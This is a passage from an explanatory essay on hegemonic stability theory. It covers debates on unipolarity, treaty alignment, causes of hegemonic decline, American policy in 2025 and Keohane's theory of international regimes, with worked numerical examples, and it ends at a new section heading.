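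Eichengreen also used a simple game to ask whether a large country can stop small ones from breaking the rules. Suppose each devaluation disrupts world payments at a total cost of 10, shared among countries in proportion to their size. The country that devalues also captures output worth 6 from the other.

With two equal countries, each bears 5 of the cost of a disruption. A country that devalued would gain 1 if the other did nothing. But the other would retaliate, because it would win back 6 at a further cost of 5. Each would end up 10 worse off, so neither devalues.

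Now suppose that one country makes up nine-tenths of the world economy. The small country bears only 1 of the disruption, so it gains 5 by devaluing. The large country loses 15, but retaliating would win back only 6 and lose it another 9, so it does nothing. Because of its size, it can't credibly threaten to retaliate. It could instead pay the small country not to devalue, and any payment between 5 and 15 would leave both better off.

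In this model, a hegemon is more likely to pay other countries to comply than to force them to. This matches American behaviour in the Marshall Plan years better than the coercive version of the theory does. But the result depends on the game being played only once. As Eichengreen acknowledges, a large country that expects many such disputes might accept a loss in the first to discourage the rest.

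He thought that dependence on a hegemon could itself destabilize a monetary system and contribute to its collapse. Under Bretton Woods the world needed more dollars every year, but the more dollars foreigners held, the less certain it was that the United States could exchange them all for gold. He concluded that hegemony helps explain some periods and some functions, but that every system also needed cooperation among several countries. This is strong evidence against the claim that a hegemon is sufficient, though a hegemon may still make cooperation easier.

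### Is a world with one great power more peaceful?

Statistical studies have linked concentrated power to peace in some cases and to war in others. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) measured how unequally population, industry and military strength were divided among the major powers between 1820 and 1965. Greater concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Mansfield (1992) found that wars involving major powers were most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration, the same levels at which trade was lowest.

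The argument became more pressing when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a rival. Many realists expected other states to form a coalition against it. William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that they would not, and that *unipolarity*, a system with only one great power, tends towards peace. Great powers have often fought over which of them should lead, but when one state is far ahead in every kind of power, no other state has a realistic chance of replacing it. The others also have less reason to fear one another, since the leading state can intervene in their quarrels.

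Wohlforth did not think Britain had ever held this position. Britain led in trade and at sea, but Russia and later Germany had far stronger armies, so governments could disagree about who was ahead. This explains why British wealth did not prevent the Crimean War or Prussia's wars against Denmark, Austria and France. Without Britain, his theory rested on a single case, which was eight years old when he wrote.

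Nuno Monteiro (2011) replied in *Unrest Assured* that Wohlforth had counted only wars between great powers. A sole great power has no equal to fight, but it can still fight small states. The United States had been at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. By Monteiro's count, great powers spent 59 per cent of their years at war under unipolarity, compared with 16 per cent when there were two great powers and 18 per cent when there were several.

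He explained this by arguing that a small state opposed by the dominant power has no great-power sponsor under unipolarity, whereas during the Cold War it could look to the other superpower for protection. The small state therefore has more reason to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has more reason to attack before it succeeds. If the dominant power withdraws from a region instead, the states there may fight one another.

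The 59 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because it describes one country over 22 years. A different president might have stayed out of Iraq, which would have lowered it considerably. It also counts a year of bombing Serbia the same as a year of the First World War. Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because Wohlforth was explaining why the great powers did not fight each other and Monteiro was explaining why the strongest one fought so often. Wohlforth's question matters more if order means the absence of wars on the scale of 1914 or 1939. But nuclear weapons, which predate unipolarity, could also explain the peace between the great powers.

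### Treaties and coercion

In the largest recent test, Broner and colleagues collected about 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 to measure how far countries had aligned their policies with each other. They counted a country as a hegemon if it held more than a tenth of world power on an index of military, economic, technological and diplomatic strength, so there could be several hegemons at once.

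Being a hegemon added about 5 percentage points to a country's share of the world's new treaties, after allowing for population, exports and lasting differences between countries. This is a large effect, since even the greatest powers account for only 10 to 25 per cent. Treaty-making also shifted towards rising powers. South American countries turned from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century, and much of the world has turned from the United States to China since the 1990s. *Hegemony and International Alignment* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that hegemons also bring other countries' votes at the United Nations closer to their own.

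Countries that sign more treaties with each other in turn trade more with each other. Within the same pair of countries over time, having signed twice as many treaties in the previous twenty years is associated with about 7 per cent more trade. Past treaties predict present trade but future treaties do not, which is some evidence that the treaties come first. Two countries that both sign many treaties with the United States also trade more with each other. Broner and colleagues still warn that they have shown a correlation, not causation.

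Another problem with using these results to support hegemonic stability theory is that shares of the world's treaties always add up to 100 per cent, so a country's larger share doesn't show that its power increased the total. The timing of changes in the total also fits the theory poorly. New treaties rose from about 80 a year in the 1870s to almost 200 before the First World War, while Britain's lead was shrinking. Signings of multilateral treaties began to fall before 2001, close to the peak of American dominance. The study is good evidence that countries adapt to whichever power is rising, but weaker evidence that the world as a whole becomes more orderly when one power is far ahead.

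*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) suggests how a hegemon might divide the world economy instead. Countries gain by relying on the hegemon's banks and markets, but the more they do so, the more the hegemon can demand by threatening to cut them off. So each country tries to protect itself by using other suppliers. This may be sensible for one country, but it makes the shared system less useful to the rest, and if many countries do it, they can all end up poorer.

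They also find that a hegemon's leverage rises steeply as it approaches control of a whole sector. If a country gets 95 per cent of its payment services from the hegemon and loses them overnight, its other suppliers would have to grow twentyfold to fill the gap. At 90 per cent, they would have to grow tenfold. A little diversification can therefore make a country much safer. They estimate that American leverage comes mainly from finance and Chinese leverage from manufacturing.

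### Too few hegemons

Broner and colleagues have more than a million observations of trade between pairs of countries, but these do not add to the number of hegemons. When they used historians' judgements instead of the power index, only Britain before 1920 and the United States from 1940 counted as hegemons. The usual account covers only three periods, two open ones with a hegemon and a closed one between them. If openness had nothing to do with hegemony and each period were equally likely to be open or closed, all three would match the theory one time in eight. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less before they rule out chance.

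Scholars disagree about which earlier states were hegemons, so adding earlier cases doesn't help. O'Brien, in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, notes that writers have called Sung China, Venice, Genoa, Florence, Milan and the Dutch Republic hegemons. Few of these dominated anything like a world economy. If Lacher and Germann are right about Britain, the only case left is the United States after 1945, and one case can't establish a general rule.

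Even the dates of Britain's hegemony are uncertain. Krasner puts the peak of British power around 1880, but scholars who date the end of its hegemony to then must explain why trade grew so fast between 1900 and 1913. If they extend it to 1914, they avoid this problem but have to explain the tariffs of the 1880s and 1890s.

Dominance and openness may also have a common cause. Industrialization made Britain rich before its rivals and produced the railways and steamships that made trade cheap. The Second World War left the United States with 60 per cent of the world's gold stock and its competitors' factories in ruins. Trade would probably have grown quickly from such a low point as Europe rebuilt, whatever the United States did. But the First World War also left a dominant American economy and a Europe that needed rebuilding, and governments raised tariffs in the 1920s. Recovery alone is therefore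 not enough to open markets, and American policy after 1945 probably made a real difference.

### Lake's verdict

David Lake (1993) reviewed two decades of this research in *Leadership, Hegemony, and the International Economy: Naked Emperor or Tattered Monarch with Potential?* and judged the theory flawed but promising. Lake, who had earlier studied American trade strategy in *Power, protection, and free trade* (1988), thought much of the confusion came from treating two theories as one.

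Kindleberger's *leadership theory* concerns who supplies the basic services that international exchange needs. *Hegemony theory*, from Krasner and Gilpin, explains open trade by the interests and power of states. Evidence against one need not count against the other. For example, the growth of trade between 1900 and 1913 is a problem for hegemony theory but has no bearing on whether one large lender could have stopped the panic of 1931. Lake judged that scholars had not yet stated either theory precisely enough to test it properly.

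Leadership theory has held up better against the historical record than hegemony theory. The struggle for gold between the wars and American aid after 1945 both support it, provided that a group such as the Group of Ten can also lead. The safest claim left for hegemony theory is that a dominant economy usually has reasons to prefer open markets. Whether it acts on those reasons depends on its domestic politics, as it did in 1930 and does again under the present American tariffs.

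## Why do hegemonic orders weaken?

British dominance lasted about a century, and Gilpin thought in 1981 that American dominance was already under severe strain after a few decades. In his theory, a dominant state expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brings in. From then on, the cost of holding its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. Other writers put more weight on the hegemon's currency, its domestic politics or its treatment of its partners. A hegemon may lose the means to uphold an order or only the will to do so, and other states can find it hard to tell which has happened.

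### Followers catch up

A state usually gets ahead through better technology or organization, and other states can copy both. Gilpin explains that a follower can adopt methods that already work without repeating the failed experiments, and can build new factories without having old ones to protect. German tribes learned Roman ways of fighting, and Mongol horsemen learned Chinese metalworking before they conquered China. Modern trade and foreign investment also spread techniques, so a hegemon that keeps markets open helps its future rivals grow.

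Suppose the leader's economy is four times as large as a follower's, and that the leader grows by 2 per cent a year and the follower by 5 per cent. The follower gains on the leader by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.02 each year, or about 2.9 per cent. The lead disappears once those gains have multiplied to 4:

ln 4 ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 48 years

The leader's economy grows in every year of its relative decline and ends up about 2.6 times as large as it was at the start.

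The result depends heavily on the follower keeping up its pace, and followers often slow down once they have copied most of what there is to copy. In the example, the follower reaches half the leader's size after 24 years. If its growth then falls to 3 per cent, it needs another 71 years to draw level, or 95 in total.

China's growth shows that a rival can catch up quickly, but also that it may not overtake the leader. By the World Bank's figures, at market exchange rates, the American economy was more than eight times as large as China's in 2000 and only about a third larger in 2021. By 2024 the gap had widened again to more than 50 percent, because Chinese growth had slowed, American prices had risen faster and the dollar had strengthened. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so its total output could overtake America's while the average Chinese person still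 earned little more than a quarter as much as the average American.

### The cost of order outgrows the income

Gilpin divides a country's income into protection, consumption and investment. Protection gets more expensive for a hegemon because its rivals grow stronger, weapons cost more, and allies leave it to pay for shared defense. Its people, now rich, also want to consume more. Cutting investment is often easiest for the government, but this slows growth and makes the next budget harder to balance.

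Suppose a hegemon initially spends 5 per cent of its income on upholding an order. If that cost grows by 4 per cent a year and income by 2 per cent, the share reaches 10 per cent after 36 years and 20 per cent after 71.

Gilpin's best example is the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century. It led Europe in shipping, industry and finance, but had to fight off a growing number of enemies. It paid for its fleets and armies by taxing land, which raised food prices. Workers then needed higher wages, so Dutch goods cost more and sold less well abroad. The Dutch remained rich, but they lost the surplus that had supported their position, and Britain overtook them.

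The historian Paul Kennedy made a similar argument famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He used the term "imperial overstretch" for what happens when a state's military commitments outgrow the economy that pays for them, and he thought the United States was at risk of it.

The American figures don't fit this account well. Gilpin quotes a calculation by Harold and Margaret Sprout that Britain's annual military spending in the 1860s, adjusted for inflation, was only 1 to 2 per cent of what the United States spent in the 1950s and early 1960s. But the American economy of the 1950s was roughly twenty times as large as the British economy of the 1860s, so relative to income the United States spent perhaps two and a half to five times as much. American defence spending has since fallen from 9 per cent of national product in 1964 to a little over 3 per cent today. Gilpin himself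 noted that modern states tend to spend a smaller share of income on protection than earlier ones did.

The Soviet Union is a better case of overstretch. Western estimates often put its military spending in the 1980s at around 15 per cent of output or higher, when its economy had almost stopped growing. Rising costs can therefore bring down a dominant power, but this does not seem inevitable.

### The Triffin dilemma

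A hegemon whose currency serves as the world's money has a further problem, which the economist Robert Triffin described around 1960. Under Bretton Woods, other countries could get the extra dollars they needed for trade only if the United States paid out more abroad than it took in. But every extra dollar held abroad made the American promise to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce less believable.

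Suppose the hegemon has gold worth $20 billion and foreigners hold $10 billion of its currency. If their holdings grow by 5 per cent a year along with trade, they exceed the gold after about 14 years. From then on, the hegemon can't exchange all of that currency for gold, so each central bank has a reason to ask for gold before the others do. The hegemon could prevent this by supplying less money, but then there would be too little for world trade. This choice is called the **Triffin dilemma**.

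A hegemon can face the dilemma without being extravagant, though extravagance makes it worse. According to Gilpin, the United States paid for its world role out of its trade surplus and gold reserves until about 1959. In the 1960s it increasingly printed dollars to pay for troops abroad, foreign aid, corporate investment and the war in Vietnam. Its allies accepted the dollars partly because they wanted American protection, in effect lending the United States the money to defend them.

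The end of gold convertibility in 1971 brought down the Bretton Woods rules, but the dollar remained the world's main currency. The Triffin dilemma therefore explains well why one set of monetary rules failed. It explains less well why a hegemon declines, since the United States kept most of its advantages after ending convertibility.

### Refusing the job

In 1918 the United States had the world's largest economy, and its wartime allies owed it billions of dollars. President Wilson had designed a League of Nations to keep the peace. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty that created it, and the United States never joined. The government still expected the Europeans to repay their war debts, but in 1922 Congress raised tariffs. The tariffs made repayment harder, because the Europeans could earn dollars only by selling goods to Americans.

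The United States had the means, and it is too simple to say that it lacked the will. In the final vote, in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations attached and 35 opposed it, leaving it seven votes short of the necessary two-thirds. Wilson had told his supporters to reject the reservations. With a different voting rule or a more flexible president, the United States would probably have joined.

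The United States was refusing to become a hegemon rather than ceasing to be one. In *Hegemony and After*, Keohane gives a reason why an established hegemon might also lose interest. Other states have an incentive to leave the work to the leader, so its burdens tend to grow. Most voters in a democracy give little attention to foreign policy and would rather have lower taxes or better benefits, so without an immediate threat they tend to become less willing to pay for leadership. Keohane adds that supporters of an active foreign policy have a reason to exaggerate threats.

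A hegemon's success can undermine its support at home. If it keeps the peace for two generations, most of its voters will never have lived through the kind of war its spending was meant to prevent.

### Predation

A hegemon can also use its position to extract money and concessions from its partners. Athens did this in the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities that it led from 478 BC, at first against Persia. Members contributed ships or money, and in 454 BC the Athenians moved the League's treasury from the island of Delos to Athens. DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, dates the end of Athenian hegemony to this move, after which, he writes, the Athenian leader Pericles "began embezzling its funds".

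Allies that resented paying tribute revolted, and Athens put the revolts down by force. By the time Sparta demanded concessions, the Athenians felt trapped. According to Thucydides, their envoys said it was "no longer safe to give up our empire", because almost everyone now hated them and any city they released would go over to Sparta.

Whether a hegemon risks a profitable arrangement like this depends on how long it expects to lead. Suppose it gains 10 a year from willing partners. It could instead extract 25 a year for two years, after which they would find alternatives and it would get nothing. Ignoring interest, extraction would bring in 50 in total. Cooperation would bring in 200 over another twenty years of leadership, but only 30 over three. A hegemon that believes it is declining therefore has more reason to extract, and doing so can bring on the decline even if the belief was wrong.

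A politician's time horizon may be shorter than the country's. A president who cares only about a four-year term would compare 50 with 40 and choose extraction, even though the country would lose by it. This qualifies the argument that a hegemon will restrain itself out of concern for the future, since the people who decide may have left office before the losses come.

### Exit and counter-coalitions

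How the partners respond depends on what alternatives they have. *Exit from Hegemony* (Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, 2020) describes three routes out of an American-led order. In *exit from above*, other great powers contest the order and build alternatives to its institutions. In *exit from below*, weaker states turn to a different patron. In *exit from within*, political movements inside the hegemon and its core allies work against the order.

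Kyrgyzstan is a good example of exit from below. After 2001 the United States used the Manas air base there to supply its war in Afghanistan. In February 2009 Russia promised the Kyrgyz government about $2 billion in loans and aid, and the government announced it would close the base. The United States kept it open by raising the rent from about $17 million to $60 million a year, but Kyrgyzstan closed it in 2014. The United States had lost its position as the only available patron, although it had not become weaker in any ordinary sense. It therefore had to pay more for the same cooperation and had less power to attach conditions.

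The order's success may also lead the hegemon to withdraw from it. In *International Institutions In an Era of Populism, Nationalism, and Diffusion of Power*, a lecture given soon after Trump's first election, Keohane (2016) observed that open markets had greatly reduced inequality between people worldwide, mostly by enriching China and India. But many workers' incomes in rich countries stagnated, and those who lost out in places like Ohio could vote in American elections, unlike the people in Asia who had gained. Keohane also blamed scholars, including himself, for paying too little attention as businesses shaped the rules of trade and investment to suit themselves.

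A counter-coalition is a stronger response than exit, because its members join forces to constrain the dominant state. DeLong argues that Habsburg Spain, and France after it, never became hegemons because they provoked such coalitions whenever they tried to impose their will. He thinks a hegemon has to show enough restraint to avoid provoking one.

It is also harder for countries to organize a coalition against the strongest state than to leave its order. Restraining that state benefits every country that fears it, so each would rather let others take the risk. But a country can buy from a new supplier or accept a Russian loan without getting others to agree. This is another reason to give less weight to the absence of a coalition against America, which Mandelbaum cited in its favour. Countries may be leaving one at a time, as Canada has begun to do with the trade and security deals that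 Carney listed at Davos.

### Does decline end in war?

Gilpin thought that a declining hegemon could either find more resources or cut its costs. Higher taxes and tribute provoke resistance, and economic renewal is difficult because established groups defend their privileges. The hegemon can cut costs by giving up some of its commitments, but rivals and allies may see this as weakness.

Britain managed its commitments rather well before 1914. It accepted American primacy in the Caribbean in the 1890s, allied with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. This let it concentrate on Germany, with which it could not reach an agreement.

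If neither response works, the rules match the distribution of power less and less. Rising states want rules, territory and status that match their new strength, while the old leader still holds what it won earlier. Gilpin argued that states have usually settled this conflict through *hegemonic war*, a war over who will govern the system, fought with few limits and involving nearly all the major states. His modern examples are the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, and the two world wars. The winners then rewrite the rules, and the cycle starts again.

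A leader may start such a war because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose its position is worth 100 and a war would do it 30 worth of damage, whether it wins or loses. If it has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 40 to it. If its chance falls to 30 per cent in ten years, fighting will be worth nothing, and the challenger will be able to demand almost everything. The leader might accept a compromise today that left it with 60, but the challenger cannot credibly promise to keep to that split once it is stronger. In Gilpin's account, the declining state fights to limit its losses.

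The main objection is that the theory rests on a few wars chosen in hindsight. To know how dangerous decline is, one would also have to count the shifts in power that did not lead to war. Gilpin found no dominant power that had willingly conceded dominance to a rising one. Yet Britain gave way to the United States without fighting it, although the change took two wars against Germany to complete.

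The Soviet Union is a more awkward case. In 1981 Gilpin considered it the rising challenger, and he warned that a superpower might become dangerous if it stopped believing that history was on its side. Within about ten years the Soviet leaders had lost that belief, yet they gave up Eastern Europe without a war. Nuclear weapons may be part of the reason. They make a hegemonic war so destructive that the leader in the example would expect war losses far above 30, so waiting is better even if its position keeps getting worse.

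Some writers have claimed that such wars recur at regular intervals. The political scientist George Modelski described cycles of about a hundred years, each beginning and ending with a global war. Gilpin objected that nobody had found a mechanism that would produce such cycles. Goldstein, who studied long cycles himself, considered them particularly unsuited to predicting hegemonic war. With one war a century, five hundred years of history provide only about five observations.

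### The false alarm of the 1970s and 1980s

Most scholars in the field once believed that they were watching American hegemony end, and they had figures to support them. Besides the fall in the country's share of world output, *A Really Big Question* lists several others:

| | Around 1950 | By the mid-1970s |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world output | One-third | Under one-quarter |
| American share of world manufacturing | Nearly half | Under one-third |
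| American share of world trade | About 33 per cent | Under 24 per cent |

The United States had also become a net oil importer and was changing from the world's largest creditor into a debtor. Keohane wrote in his 1984 book *After Hegemony* that American leadership was "unlikely to be revived in this century".

A few scholars disagreed. Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, distinguished a country's *power base*, such as its share of world output, from its *control over outcomes*. He found that American control had not declined substantially, especially if one counted security as well as economics. For example, the growth of West Germany and Japan did much to reduce the American share of world output, but it also strengthened the American side in the Cold War, because both were allies that hosted American troops.

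Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, argued in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987) that the United States had not lost its hegemony. The dollar was still the world's leading currency, American companies had about half of the world market for services, and the United States led in new technology. Strange traced many of the world economy's problems to the American political system rather than to a loss of American power. She also suspected that American academics found the idea of decline convenient, because a country that has lost its power cannot be held responsible for what goes wrong.

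The dissenters turned out to be right, at least for that century. The figures for 1950 were a poor baseline, since much of the later fall reflected other countries' postwar recovery. Most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s. If the American share of output had kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would have been below 19 per cent by 2000. Krasner conceded in 1989 that the American position had stabilized. Keohane later wrote of Strange, "I should have listened to her earlier."

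The dissenters were also lucky. The Soviet Union dissolved and Japan stagnated for a decade, which made the United States look stronger by comparison, and they had predicted neither event. They had good reasons to doubt that American hegemony had already ended, but those reasons could not show that it would keep growing more secure.

This was one of several such alarms. *Power Down* (Vucetic 2020), a review of Cooley and Nexon's book, lists them, starting with the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. By 2012 the writer Josef Joffe had counted five waves of pessimism in sixty years. In 1961 Henry Kissinger warned that the United States could not withstand another fifteen years of decline like the previous fifteen. Most historians now regard those previous fifteen years as the height of its power. This record is a reason to ask for better evidence of decline, but it doesn't show that the next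 warning will be wrong.

### Lost capacity or changed will?

Keohane changed his mind again in 2016. In the lecture on populism, he said Joseph Nye had clearly won the late-1980s argument with Kennedy about American decline, but that the end of American hegemony was now in sight for the first time. He thought shifts in material strength were fairly modest and worried more about *internal coherence*, a society's ability to agree on a purpose and act on it. His example was France in 1940, which he thought had fallen more from a collapse in coherence than from a lack of resources.

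Nye had expected American primacy to last until about 2041, but he later suggested in *The Rise and Fall of American Hegemony From Wilson to Trump* (2019) that populist politics at home might be a greater threat to the American position than rising powers abroad.

The second Trump administration then questioned whether the position was worth having on the old terms. In April 2025 the chairman of its Council of Economic Advisers, Stephen Miran, gave a speech that used the vocabulary of hegemonic stability theory. Miran (2025), in *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, described American military protection and the dollar as two "global public goods" on which other countries were free riding. He suggested five ways in which they could pay:

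- accept American tariffs without retaliating
- open their markets and buy more American goods
- spend more on defence and buy more American weapons
- build factories in the United States
- "simply write checks" to the US Treasury

In Kindleberger's theory, the leader accepts an undue share of the burden. Miran wanted the United States to remain the leader but stop carrying that extra share. He argued that this change was necessary as well as fair. In his view, foreign demand keeps the dollar too expensive, which makes American goods uncompetitive abroad. The country has lost more than a third of its manufacturing jobs since their peak, and Miran argued that without factories it could supply neither defence nor a trusted currency. This updates Triffin's argument, with the loss of industry replacing the depletion of gold reserves.

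The argument is stronger for defence than for the dollar. Manufacturing's share of employment has also fallen in Germany and Japan, which have run trade surpluses for many years and do not issue the world's main currency. Khazanah Research Institute's *Trump wants world to subsidise US empire* objects that the dollar's role is usually considered an "exorbitant privilege", and Miran concedes that it has kept American borrowing cheap. Conversable Economist's *Does the US Benefit When the US Dollar Is the Global Reserve Currency* (2025) finds Miran's position surprising, because Trump had threatened countries that abandoned the dollar with a 100 per cent tariff. That threat would make little sense if the dollar's role were a net loss to the United States.

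If the United States already profits from issuing the dollar, any charge to other countries for using it would be what Tilly calls tribute, a payment beyond the cost of the service. Asking allies to pay more for their own defence is easier to justify. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related areas by 2035.

The White House's December 2025 National Security Strategy went further than Miran. It announced that the days of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" were over, and that wealthy allies must take primary responsibility for their regions. It gave priority to the Western Hemisphere. It also criticized earlier governments for seeking permanent American domination of the world, and for overestimating the country's ability to pay for both a large welfare state and a large foreign-policy and military establishment.

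The document therefore gives both explanations, that the United States could not afford its old role and that the role was not in the national interest anyway. The claim about cost is hard to accept as it stands, because American taxes take about a quarter of national income, compared with about a third in the average rich country. The Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* points out that defence spending is lower as a share of national income than it was for most of the past century, and that Americans have been unwilling to pay for more.

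Comparing the United States with China gives better evidence of lost capacity. China builds around half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage and the United States builds almost none, which would matter in a long war at sea. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom DeLong quotes, argues that the United States can match China's industrial scale only by combining its market with those of its allies. But the administration has put tariffs on those allies. If Smith is right, becoming less willing to cooperate with allies also reduces capacity, since much of that capacity was theirs.

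DeLong thinks the United States gave up its hegemony largely by choice and will not get it back. A later president could lower the tariffs and repeat the old promises, but other governments would know that the next election might reverse them. Nye (2025) was less certain. He asked whether this was a new kind of decline or another cyclical disruption, and thought nobody might know before 2029. By then some of the answer will depend on spending that is hard to undo, because a country that has built its own arms factories and signed long contracts with other suppliers will need the American guarantee less, even if it trusts that guarantee again.

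## Can cooperation continue after a hegemon declines?

The main argument of Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is that governments with shared interests can keep cooperating after a hegemon declines, because the regimes the hegemon helped build are still useful to them and are easier to maintain than to create. This argument doesn't depend on the book's mistaken forecast about American leadership.

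Keohane owed part of the idea to Kindleberger, whom he heard talk about *transaction costs* at a conference in Minneapolis in June 1978. These are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating a deal and checking that the partner keeps it. The term was new to Keohane. About eighteen months later, he realized that transaction costs might explain why governments that distrust one another still set up common rules.

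### Why governments want regimes

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, called hegemonic stability theory one-sided because it explains who supplies regimes but assumes that governments want them. The theory also doesn't explain why regimes often change long after power has shifted, or why there were far more of them in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, when Britain was supposedly the hegemon.

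To explain the demand for regimes, he inverted a result by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had shown that people who harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. Governments never have any of these conditions, so a regime is useful if it supplies even a little of what is missing. Suppose two governments want to exchange a lower tariff on steel for a lower tariff on wheat. They need rules for how to classify the goods, who will check compliance, and what happens if one of them breaks the deal. A trade regime lets them use rules that governments worked out years earlier instead of having to negotiate their own first.

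Keohane compared regimes to contracts rather than governments. States bend the rules and renegotiate them, and nothing enforces them automatically. He also warned that a regime that benefits its members may hurt outsiders, as a cartel does.

A regime takes much more effort to set up than to run each year. Suppose one costs 100 to negotiate and 5 a year to run, and is at first worth 12 a year to its members. They net 7 a year, which is worth 140 today at 5 per cent interest, so they have reason to build it. If its value later falls to 8 a year, they net 3, which is worth only 60. They wouldn't build it now, but they still gain by keeping it. If it breaks down while its value is this low, they won't spend another 100 to rebuild it.

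Creating a regime is difficult because every government would like the others to do the negotiating. In Keohane's account, the hegemon solves this problem by building the regime while it is strong. In the model by Stone and colleagues, a very large leading state also builds institutions, and it demands a lot from a few partners. A smaller leading state gathers a broader group whose members each contribute less. A hegemon's decline may therefore bring more participants and shallower commitments.

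### What monitoring is worth

Fear of cheating is easiest to study in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two governments have promised to keep their markets open, and in each round either can cheat, say with a hidden subsidy. Each gets R = 3 if both keep the promise and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a government gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

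In a game without a fixed end, the future can restrain them. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit received in the next round. It is lower for an impatient government, or one that doubts the relationship will last. Suppose each keeps its promise until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Keeping the promise is worth R ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

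δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71.

For a government with a discount factor of 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5, while cheating is worth 6.5 if the other side finds out after one round and 8.9 if that takes two. The government therefore keeps its promise in the first case and cheats in the second, though its interests are the same. If detection took twelve rounds, only governments with a discount factor above 0.94 would be honest. An inspectorate that publishes its reports promptly can therefore deter some cheating that would otherwise take a hegemon's threats to prevent. Stone and colleagues model an institution as an investment that speeds up the game, so that breaches come to light and draw sanctions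 sooner.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two very patient governments that both expect cheating will both cheat, which is also an equilibrium. Permanent punishment is also dangerous when governments make mistakes. If each round has a 5 per cent chance that somebody mistakes an honest act for cheating, cooperation will last only twenty rounds on average. States therefore gain from a judge they trust as well as an inspector.

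### The oil shocks of 1979 and 1980

Keohane's own test was the International Energy Agency (IEA). Sixteen oil-importing countries, led by the United States, founded it in November 1974 after the Arab oil embargo. Its members promised to hold emergency stocks and to share oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent.

The Iranian revolution cut oil supplies in early 1979, but by less than 7 per cent. In March the members agreed to reduce their demand by about 5 per cent. Each government then had reason to fear that others would buy whatever it left on the market, and companies and governments bid against one another to build up their stocks. In May the United States began paying a subsidy of $5 a barrel on imported heating oil, which infuriated the Europeans because it drew oil away from them. Prices roughly doubled within a year, although the world produced more oil in 1979 than in 1978.

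In September 1980 Iraq invaded Iran, and the market lost nearly 4 million barrels a day. This time the IEA's members agreed to draw on their stocks and to discourage companies from buying at panic prices. Prices rose for a few months and then fell back. Keohane concluded that the agency failed in 1979 but helped modestly in 1980, by giving governments information and some assurance that others were holding back too. The formal sharing scheme was not used in either crisis.

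The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Keohane partly recognized. In 1980 oil stocks were unusually large, demand was falling and Saudi Arabia raised its output, so prices might have settled without the IEA. The United States also never left the agency. After Russia invaded Ukraine, members agreed in April 2022 to release 120 million barrels, about half of them from American stocks. If the United States had not declined much, the IEA shows that a regime can help a hegemon and its allies cooperate, but provides little evidence about cooperation without a hegemon.

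### Grieco's objection

The political scientist Joseph Grieco thought that Keohane had missed a second fear. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) he argued that governments worry about cheating and also about a partner that keeps its promises and gains more from the deal, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Gowa's doubts about free trade between rivals were similar. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

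U = V − s(W − V)

A state values an agreement at V − s(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and s measures how much it minds a gap between them. Suppose an agreement gives state A 3 and state B 5. If they are old allies, s might be 0.2, and A values the deal at 2.6. If they are rivals and s is 2, A values it at −1 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. Better monitoring for cheating won't help, because A is objecting to B's larger gain.

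Snidal replied in 1991 that this fear matters less when there are many states. If C, D and E stay outside the deal, A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of each of the others. If A refuses, B may make the same deal with C, which would leave A behind both. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in the same year that a partner's larger gain is threatening only if the partner could profitably turn it into military force. Keohane later accepted that relative gains matter under some conditions, which shifted the debate from whether governments care about relative gains to when they do.

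Both replies are weakest when applied to two very large rivals. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow China down, at a cost to its own chipmakers. Grieco's formula explains that policy better than a fear of cheating does.

### Why members stay

Ikenberry adds reasons why regimes last even when members grow less enthusiastic. Companies build factories expecting tariffs to stay low, ministries hire people who know the procedures, and both then lobby to keep the rules. A rival arrangement has to be enough of an improvement to justify the disruption of switching. He also thought rising states would find the American-led order easier to join than to overthrow, because its rules gave newcomers access to markets and some say in decisions. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 fits this view well.

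He had expected any serious challenge to the order to come from outside, but in 2017, after Trump took office, he wrote that the United States was undermining the order it had built. Leaving would harm the United States too, but it could withstand the harm more easily than a small country could. It can also do a good deal of damage without formally leaving.

### The WTO's appeals body

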